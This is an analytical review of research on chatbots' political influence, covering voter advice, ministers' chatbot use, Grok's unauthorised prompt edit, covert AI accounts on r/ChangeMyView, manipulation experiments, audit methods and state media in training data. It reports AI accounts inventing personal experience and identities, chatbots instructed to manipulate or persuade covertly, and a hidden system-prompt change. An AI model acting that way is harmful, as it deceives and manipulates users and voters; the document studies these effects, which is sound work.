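Some chatbots did recommend candidates, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In a case described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude how to vote in an open mayoral primary to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt lost.

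ChatGPT was more cautious with Johnson, telling him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. In the blog post *Use AI This Election*, a Californian voter likewise began by describing his politics and favourite writers, then asked Claude for advice on each race.

When people state their values first, a chatbot will probably give different advice to different people, so it is less likely to push the whole electorate in one direction. It could still coordinate people who share values. If thousands of liberal Democrats worried about Pratt and all got Taylor's answer, Bass would gain votes from people who preferred Raman. Taylor's conversation can't show whether others got the same advice. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying how answers vary by user, but Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers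 Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

Rafael Batista, a behavioural researcher interviewed by NPR, fears that chatbots will pick out facts that support a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with a sycophantic chatbot gives some reason to doubt this, though it concerned decisions such as how to invest money.

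### Ministers and officials

Slanted advice can have more effect on a minister, who may change a law, than on a voter with a single vote. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* covers how governments in Germany, Switzerland and the UK use chatbots and how little outsiders can find out about it.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day. He gives the chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both accounts may be true if the ministry doesn't count working through ideas with a chatbot as official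 use. In that case, a disclosure rule limited to official use would miss the conversations most likely to influence him.

New Scientist obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had given ChatGPT. He had asked, among other things, which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Officials also used Redbox, a chatbot the government built for its staff. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week, about five per user. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial tools had become available.

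There is less evidence about legislators, perhaps because records are harder to get. AlgorithmWatch focused on governments because transparency rules often cover officials but not politicians and advisers outside government.

The best-known suspected case of chatbots influencing policy is the list of tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the numbers, then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls the link unprovable. An official could easily have thought of such a simple formula without a chatbot, and only the officials' prompts or drafts could show whether they used one.

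AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with the kind of prompts that officials might write. One prompt asked for an evidence-based position to present to a named politician. Changing the politician from a member of the centre-left SPD to one from the centre-right CDU reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence best supported. Similar changes had no such effect in other cases, so the tests show that this can happen but not how often.

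In that example, an official would give a minister a briefing that suits the minister's party, while believing it was neutral. And if several officials prompt the same chatbot in similar ways, the minister may wrongly think they reached the same view independently.

### Grok's replies about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated public posts on the social network X. People who asked it about a baseball player's salary or a television channel's name change got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". That February, a South African court had dismissed the idea of such a genocide as imaginary. Grok described the claim as disputed in some replies, but in others it wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real.

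Users noticed within hours and posted screenshots. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. California time, directing the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its rules. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

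The change was easy to detect because the replies were public and unrelated to the questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, people would probably have had to compare the replies with Grok's earlier answers to notice the change. Outsiders also had to rely on xAI for the explanation, since a chatbot's description of its own instructions can be wrong.

The incident shows how quickly one edit can reach a chatbot's users, but not whether the edit changed anyone's opinion, because the public record of replies and complaints doesn't include what readers believed before and after. A remark about genocide in answer to a question about baseball may also be unusually unconvincing. Even remarks chosen to fit the conversation had very little effect in the eight-week field experiment.

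### Covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment and analyses the comments that the forum's moderators later released.

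For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, an AI judge picked one, and the system published it after a random delay. Some replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1, and others from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For the personalised replies, other models inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The agents also had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations.

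The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the tactics in 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, and people checked samples of its work.

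| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with the other person or a challenge to their assumptions | 93% |
| A concession or partial agreement | 73% |
| An appeal to outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| A claim to authority from personal experience | 65% |
| A claim about the writer's own identity, such as a profession | 43% |
| A reference to the other person's identity or group | 46% |

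The typical comment therefore conceded something, then disagreed and backed the disagreement with a source or with an experience the model could not have had. Earlier studies of the forum found that most counterarguments written by people made no claim to authority. Human replies from the same discussions would make a stronger comparison, since topics affect how people argue. The archive also doesn't record which model wrote each comment, so the tactics can't be traced to one system.

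These accounts were much harder to detect than Grok's change of prompt. Their comments were on topic, in a place where people expect strangers to argue with them. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so someone reading one discussion typically saw only one. A single comment by someone who claims to be a lawyer looks ordinary. The pattern is visible only to someone who can collect all the accounts' comments, which the moderators could do because the researchers had identified the accounts.

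The deltas are weak evidence of changes in opinion. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account, so some people said that a comment had changed their view. But they had come to the forum to hear objections, and a human reply might have persuaded them too. A delta doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. Some users also questioned whether everyone the AI accounts argued with was human. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments contained, not which ones won deltas, so their results can't show that any of the tactics worked.

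Outsiders understood both incidents only after the people responsible explained them. Someone running a covert campaign would have no reason to explain it, and competent campaigns are the least likely to be noticed. A count of known incidents would therefore probably underestimate how often people try to influence others this way, and it would not measure how often they succeed.

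## How collective influence can be measured

Usage records show how often people raise a subject with a chatbot, and experiments show how far one conversation can move one person. To estimate the effect on a group, researchers have to trace the influence through six steps. A message has to reach people, and they have to accept it. The change in their views has to last and go in the same direction for most of them. It may then spread to people who never used the chatbot. Finally, the group has to decide differently because of it.

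For a group's average opinion, the first four links multiply:

average shift = share of people reached × change per person reached × share of the change that lasts × net direction.

Among people who discuss an issue with a chatbot, net direction is the share it moves towards yes minus the share it moves towards no. Suppose a chatbot discusses a ballot measure with 10% of voters and moves each of them by 10 points out of 100, 70% in favour and 30% against. If 40% of the change remains on voting day, the average opinion among all voters moves towards yes by 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 points. The formula assumes that these factors are unrelated, which would be wrong if, for example, the people who ask about politics are the hardest to persuade.

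| Link | What researchers can measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of people who receive a message in ordinary use | Good for whoever holds the logs; outsiders rely on surveys and company summaries |
| Acceptance | Change of opinion in a randomised experiment | Good |
| Persistence | The same opinion weeks or months later | Good for one open argument, missing for months of ordinary use |
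| Common direction | Average change on a fixed scale, with no instruction to persuade | A few studies |
| Spread to others | Change among people who did not use the chatbot | No established measure |
| Group decision | Votes, verdicts and allocations of money | Small experimental groups only |

### What a changed vote costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combines exposure and acceptance in one figure, the cost of each additional vote. In one experiment with 5,198 Americans, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college fees, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. In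 another experiment, on three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to get people to talk to the chatbot. This produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. If each conversation raises support by a lasting 5 percentage points, one extra vote costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48.

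For the video, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views and a real-world effect only 1% as large as in the experiment. That makes 0.05 percentage points per view and $100 per vote. The version published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science has almost the same figures, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

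The assumptions behind this comparison strongly favour the chatbot. It assumes that 1% of the video's effect would survive outside an experiment, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per vote. The chatbot is assumed to keep 100% of its experimental effect, although people who came through Meta engaged with it less willingly than the paid participants did. If it also kept only 14%, a vote won through unpaid Meta conversations would cost about $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and their method is more useful than the resulting prices.

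Low uptake also limits the scale of influence. Of 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the offer to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

The calculation's estimate of acceptance is already out of date. In later experiments with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots changed about one and a half times as many opinions on college fees as a campaign video did. The estimate of exposure applies only to a campaign that has to bring voters to its chatbot. A company with a popular chatbot already has users, but their exposure still depends on what they want to talk about. In the field experiment on stealth persuasion, Velez and colleagues searched 202,521 conversations for words connected with the 2026 midterm elections and found them in 0.74%. Anthropic reported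 a similar share of conversations about elections or voting, 0.51% in an ordinary week, though it used a different counting method.

### Being assigned and being reached

When a message reaches only some of the people assigned to receive it, researchers can report both the effect of being assigned the message and the effect of receiving it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assignment to the stealth chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations on average, but that average includes many people whose chatbot never argued about basic income.

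It might seem natural to compare the people who met an argument with those who did not. But people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from others in ways that also affect their opinion of basic income. Velez and colleagues used the random assignment instead. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Out of 100 people in the stealth group, then, the instruction made this difference for 51. If it changed nothing for the other 49, the whole average shift must come from the 51:

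0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, to two decimal places.

The 0.07 estimate is valid only if the instruction influenced people solely through the arguments the researchers counted. If it also made the chatbot slightly more or less favorable to welfare in general, some of the effect came from that, and 0.07 is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from zero to 0.136. Even 0.136 is well below the 0.36 for a single overt conversation.

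A regulator who wants to know how a hidden instruction would affect a chatbot's users needs the effect of being assigned, 0.034. The effect of being reached helps estimate what might happen if exposure changed. If 90% of users encountered the argument instead of 51%, the average shift would be about 0.06, assuming the additional users responded like those already reached.

### During the conversation and afterwards

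Most experiments record an opinion once before a conversation and once after it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their belief after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. The researchers sorted 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. 44 hardly changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed the change before the conversation ended. An average would describe neither group well. How change is distributed also matters for a vote, because a large change in half the voters can move many of them across the middle of the scale, whereas a change half as large in everyone might move only those already close to it.

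Surveying people again later shows how long an influence lasts. Five weeks after the college-fees experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on a broader immigration scale remained, compared with 56% of the effect of a person on video. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that were still present after 14 days, and contrasts them with conformity to other people, which typically fades within about three days. That contrast draws on different studies with different tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a person directly and found little difference in how much their effects faded.

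Some participants also drop out before the follow-up. About a third of those in the college-fees experiment did not return after five weeks. Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned four-week follow-up on stealth persuasion because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks fades faster or more slowly than that of one long argument.

### How often a chatbot manipulates and how well it works

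A company that wants to test a chatbot before release can count how often it uses manipulative tactics or measure whether people change their minds. Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people did both. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative tactics "propensity" and the success in changing beliefs or behaviour "efficacy". Counting tactics is much cheaper than running experiments on people, and would be enough if propensity predicted efficacy.

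Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or chose between two food supplements. They did this before and after reading one-sided cards or talking to one of two chatbots. Both chatbots had a covert goal, but one was told to manipulate and the other was told not to deceive. A belief counted as stronger if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. People who started on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the middle of the scale.

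| Topic and result | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: belief grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: belief grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: belief grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

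To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Despite this difference, the two chatbots changed policy beliefs about equally often.

Individual tactics also had mixed results. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the chatbot vilified a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only associations. A chatbot might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

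The evidence that the frequency of manipulative tactics is separate from their success is weaker outside politics, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In finance, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people whose belief grew stronger from 42% to 49%, and in health it raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. Those increases may have been caused by more frequent tactics or by the missing rule against deception.

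The count is also uncertain. The language model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Since the same model judged both chatbots, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure.

The results differed so much by topic and country that one test can't replace the others. The topics differed partly because the cards were much more effective in health, where they looked like customer reviews, so it was harder for the chatbots to outperform them. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. A test that recorded only beliefs would have ranked the countries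 in the wrong order for behaviour.

Google DeepMind has released the study's materials so that others can repeat it, and uses such tests to check its models against a risk threshold. King (2026) warns in the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study measures the acceptance step of the chain. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study of conversations between one person and one chatbot only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

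### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

The studies so far told the chatbot which side to argue. To find out whether ordinary chatbots push people in a common direction, researchers have to leave out that instruction. They then need a way to judge whether the direction is a good one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard.

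The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups with people who may disagree, and put questions to experts with competing views. They then answer the survey again. The difference between the two surveys shows how discussion changed their opinions, and people can accept the procedure as fair without first agreeing on which way opinion should move.

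Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They instructed six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, to act as discussion partners, and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of them. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics and the rest discussed travel. Conversations on the poll topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views.

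The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, both for political proposals and for those about chatbots. Neither association is likely to be due to chance. There was no such association among people who had talked about travel, so the subject of the conversation mattered, not just contact with a chatbot. The six models also moved opinions in much the same way. This is reassuring if the direction is good, but it also means that the shifts would not cancel out among people who use different chatbots.

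In the political polls, people's answers moved closer together, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Conversations with chatbots barely changed that gap, and individual answers became slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the spread may have increased because chatbots agree with users too readily. This explanation is uncertain, partly because the increase was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel, and partly because Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

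Agreement with a poll does not prove that people reasoned well. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a chatbot could move someone towards the poll's result with a bad or one-sided argument. Suppose a poll makes people more favourable to a carbon tax because they learn how rebates would work. A chatbot that falsely told users the tax would cost them nothing would produce the same shift and score equally well on this test. A chatbot could also move people away from the poll's result for a good reason, by supplying a fact that the poll's briefing left out.

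A correlation can also hide a constant slant. Suppose support for three proposals changed by −1, 0 and +1 in a poll and by +1, +2 and +3 after talks with a chatbot. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot had moved support for every proposal two points further towards approval. Evaluators should therefore also compare the size and direction of each shift.

The polls also have weaknesses. Experts choose the briefing materials, the opinions of another random sample might have changed differently, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. For these reasons, they treat a missing or negative association as a warning and do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

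They also hope to test each new model on simulated users first, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Work by Moore and colleagues suggests that asking a language model to play a voter won't be enough for this. When another language model rated how human the changes of belief looked, on a scale from 0 to 100, real people scored 80, ordinary simulated users scored about 65, and a simulator that tracked a network of related beliefs scored 81. However, the model that gave the ratings may have missed differences that a person would notice.

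### Measuring the group itself

Averages of individual changes can miss what happens to a group, so researchers need measures that describe the group's judgements as a whole. Suppose four residents rate a plan for a new library at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and vote yes if their rating is above 50. The average is 50 and the vote is tied. If a chatbot pulls everyone halfway towards the average, the ratings become 35, 45, 55 and 65, which halves the spread but leaves the average and the vote unchanged. If it instead adds 15 points to every rating, they become 35, 55, 75 and 95, and the plan passes by three votes to one even though the spread is the same as before.

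A study should report the spread of judgements, usually as a standard deviation, alongside the average shift in a fixed direction. Where a question has a correct answer, it should also report the group's own error, since a smaller spread can accompany a better or a worse judgement. Reasons and proposals have no numerical scale, so for these researchers can use the effective number of distinct answers. Wright and colleagues applied this measure to chatbots' claims, and it would also suit the letters a council receives.

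When a group divides money, the natural measure is the difference in each option's share between groups with and without a chatbot, as in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. The members of a group hear the same discussion, so researchers should count each group as one observation. Before seeing the results, they should also name the option whose share they expect to rise or fall, which Parisi and colleagues did not do.

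### Repeated audits

Between experiments, auditors can monitor a chatbot by asking it questions repeatedly, as Velez and colleagues recommend. An audit measures what a chatbot offers people, before it has influenced them. Auditors therefore need to weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question, because a strong slant on a subject nobody raises has little effect.

Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so an auditor would learn very little from a single answer per month. Suppose a chatbot favours a policy in 50% of its answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 390 answers before the change and 390 after it. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,560 answers each time. Software can collect that many cheaply, at least for a modest list of questions.

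Auditors can detect a change in a chatbot's answers more easily than they can explain it. A chatbot that searches the web may sound more critical of a minister because the minister has just resigned. Auditors can partly separate such causes by sending the same questions to several chatbots on the same day. If all the chatbots' answers change, the news is the likely cause, but if only one chatbot's answers change, its operator has probably changed something. Auditors should also keep some questions secret so that companies can't adjust their chatbots' answers to them. They should test through the public app with different user histories, because a chatbot that remembers its users may give some of them different answers from those a new account receives.

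### A study of whole towns

Whether influence spreads to other people is the hardest link to measure, because experiments on separate individuals exclude it by design. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people whose chatbot had disagreed with them later paid more attention to the quality of a research assistant's reasoning, while those whose chatbot had agreed with them paid more attention to friendliness. But the research assistant followed a script, so the study couldn't show whether a changed opinion passes from one person to the next.

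Researchers could measure collective influence by assigning different chatbots to whole communities. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a precedent from outside AI, in which Airoldi and Christakis tested how an intervention's effects spread from person to person in isolated villages. For chatbots, the communities could be towns where residents vote on how to divide a public budget among projects such as a playground, a bus shelter and a library roof. Some towns would get one developer's chatbot, some would get another's, and some would get none. Researchers could then compare the towns with and without chatbots to see whether chatbots in general make people's judgements more alike.

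Researchers could vary the share of residents who have access across the towns that get a chatbot. If people without access also change their minds, and do so more in towns where most of their neighbours have access, the influence is spreading. Researchers would measure exposure from the chatbot's logs, acceptance and common direction from surveys before and after, persistence from a survey six months later, and the group's decision from the budget.

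The main statistical difficulty is that people in the same town resemble one another. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.02, then by the formula given earlier for shared errors, 200 residents count as 200 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.02), or about 40 independent people. Researchers would need around 340 towns for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in the stealth experiment. Surveying more people in each town would hardly help, because a town can never count as more than 50 independent people. Asking residents for their opinions beforehand would help much more. Velez and colleagues did this, and their margin of error was roughly half that of a simple comparison. The same improvement here would reduce the number needed to about 85 towns per version.

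The budget vote gives only one result per town. With 50 towns in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect a chatbot's effect if it raised a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 76%, but not if it raised it to 60%. They would do better to record the share of votes or money each project receives, which can reveal a shift too small to change the winner.

The study could fail because too few people join. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 joined, fewer than one in 1,000. At that rate, about 18 people would join in a town of 20,000. To reach more, the researchers would need a council that builds the chatbot into its website, or a company willing to give its existing users different versions in different towns. Residents could also use other chatbots, which would make the towns more similar and the measured effect smaller.

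A company that switched versions without telling anyone would repeat the main fault of the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView. Participants in the stealth experiment, by contrast, consented after learning that they might encounter persuasive information. Consent is harder to get in a town, because residents who refuse to use the chatbot still have to live with a budget it may have influenced. A council could agree on the town's behalf after a public meeting, but that is weaker than individual consent.

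Researchers could reduce the risk by using only projects that the council would be happy to fund, giving no version a hidden aim and letting an independent board stop the study. They should keep it away from elections, where even a small effect could change who wins. Telling residents about the study might make them more careful, as warnings did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so a study that does this could underestimate the influence of a chatbot that people use without thinking about it.

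## Does "soft power" describe it?

Suppose researchers ran the study of whole towns and found that one chatbot had shifted public money from bus shelters to playgrounds. They would know how large the effect was, but not whether it was power or who held it. Some writers describe the international influence of chatbots as soft power. If they are right, some country or company holds that power, benefits from it and could lose it.

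### What Nye meant by soft power

The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term in 1990, when many people thought the United States was in decline. He believed comparisons of armies and economies left out a country's ability to attract others. In a 2017 essay reprinted in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (Nye, 2023), he defines soft power as the ability to get what one wants by attracting and persuading others, without coercing or paying them.

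A country that loses its appeal can also fail to get outcomes it wants. Nye argues that the Turkish government couldn't let the US move troops across Turkey in 2003 because American policies had become so unpopular with the Turkish public and parliament.

In *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (2019), Nye traces a country's soft power to its culture, values and policies. In the 1980s, for example, Nicaraguan television showed American programmes while the government was fighting American-backed guerrillas. International institutions can help too. The International Monetary Fund followed free-market principles close to America's, so the US could often get what it wanted without pressing each country separately.

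Governments control only part of this attraction. Nye credits much of America's soft power to Hollywood, Harvard, Microsoft and the basketball player Michael Jordan. He adds that companies, universities and churches have soft power of their own, which may work against their government's aims.

In Nye's view, propaganda usually fails to attract people because they don't believe it. He gives the example of a Chinese cultural institute in Manila, which would win few friends while Chinese naval vessels were chasing Philippine fishing boats. Deception falls outside soft power. In Majalla's *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye accepts that all persuasion involves framing information, but argues that framing becomes coercion when it turns into deception and limits people's choices. He calls the use of such methods "sharp power" and recommends exposing them publicly (Nye, 2018).

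Soft power is not necessarily good. Nye says that Osama bin Laden had it, because his followers were drawn to his cause.

### Three tests for a chatbot

A chatbot's influence counts as soft power in Nye's sense if it meets three conditions:

- A person, company or country holds the power.
- The holder wants the outcome that the influence produces.
- The influence works because people find the holder, or what it stands for, attractive.

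Admiration alone doesn't meet the second condition. In the 1980s, foreign companies admired Japanese factories and copied their methods, which reduced the market power of Japanese companies. Japan's influence produced a result it didn't want.

The third condition is stricter than Nye's wording, which mentions persuasion as well as attraction. If persuasion were enough, a campaign's chatbot would have soft power whenever it won an argument, even among people who despised the campaign. The term would then cover almost any intended influence that did not involve force, money or deceit. *Power, Soft or Deep?* (Baumann and Cramer, 2017) criticises Nye's concept as too unclear to be of much use in analysis, and treats rational persuasion as an alternative to power over other people rather than a form of it.

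The stricter version is more useful because evidence can contradict it. If a country influences people through its appeal, its influence should shrink when they come to dislike it.

### The case for the term

Nye wrote in 1990 that a country with a strong position in popular communication has more chances to affect what others want. The US was then exporting about seven times as many television programmes as Britain, the next largest exporter. A popular chatbot gives its home country a similar position, and users can ask it about work, marriage or politics. Nye's concept doesn't require the government to control what the chatbot says, just as the US government didn't control Hollywood.

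The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in a 2025 column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* He argues that the leading models all reason in a Western way because they learned mainly from Western text. The standards they use to judge what wins an argument, for example, come from a tradition that began in ancient Greece. In addition, most of their makers work in the San Francisco Bay Area and follow American business practices.

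Cowen believes that Chinese models share this outlook, except on questions about Chinese politics. He thinks DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, was very likely trained partly on the answers of OpenAI's models. If Chinese companies and officials come to rely on such models, he expects their thinking to move gradually in an American direction. He calls this one of the biggest soft power victories in history.

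The similarity among models' answers supports part of Cowen's argument, but he offers no measurements of how users' thinking has changed. It is also unclear who holds this power, because "the West" can't want an outcome and the US government doesn't want everything that American models might spread. For example, Cowen predicts that these models will make the rest of the world a little more "woke", but three months after his column, President Trump signed an order intended to keep "woke" AI out of federal agencies.

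The US government wants American models to spread. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exports of American chips, models and applications to allied countries, and for leading open models "founded on American values". An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme, which federal loans and guarantees could support. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, promoted open-source AI and cooperation with developing countries.

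These policies show who would hold the soft power and what outcome they want, but not that attraction produces that outcome. A ministry that chooses an American model because it comes with a cheap loan is responding to payment, which Nye counts as hard power. Its staff might later come to share the values in the model's answers, but that would be a separate effect.

### State-controlled news in training data

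A government can also affect what foreign companies' chatbots say without promoting a model of its own. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six linked studies, five of them about China.

The researchers began with about 190 million Chinese-language documents from a public collection of web text, the kind that developers use for training. They compared these with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3% to 24%.

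Companies keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of state media in commercial models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. So their training data probably included the state material.

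The third study tested whether such material changes answers by giving Llama 2, an open model, extra training on one of three sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, and ordinary web text had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model with the most training on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

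In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their choices were close to 50–50. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had asked online about Xi or the Communist Party.

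The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They also repeated three of the six studies with newer models and got similar results.

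The third study is the best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. But they added state news to a finished model that knew little Chinese, and commercial training may work differently. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, since people in countries with a controlled press may write differently about their government for other reasons. None of the six studies measured whether the models' answers changed what readers believed.

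This influence doesn't fit Nye's concept well. The Chinese government has a form of power over its newspapers and wants people to think well of it. But Waight and colleagues believe its influence on foreign chatbots has so far been unintended. Attraction also seems to play little part, because a user who reads a favourable answer from an American chatbot has no reason to connect it with Chinese newspapers.

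Nye expected propaganda to fail because people would recognise and discount it. A chatbot can remove the signs they would recognise it by. Public exposure, his remedy for covert influence, also becomes harder. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and finding the connection required large collections of text.

Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in a small study of public health advice on vaccines. An institution that publishes a lot of consistently worded text may therefore influence a chatbot even if the text is not propaganda.

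### A chatbot's stated nationality

If people accept a chatbot's arguments partly because they like its home country, the same chatbot should persuade them less when they believe it comes from a rival country. *The persuasive power of large language models ...* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults in April 2026.

Every participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The topic was either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against each person's opinion.

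On average, people moved 10.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The shift showed no statistically significant difference between those who thought the chatbot was American and those who thought it was Chinese. Both groups also conceded points at similar rates. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin.

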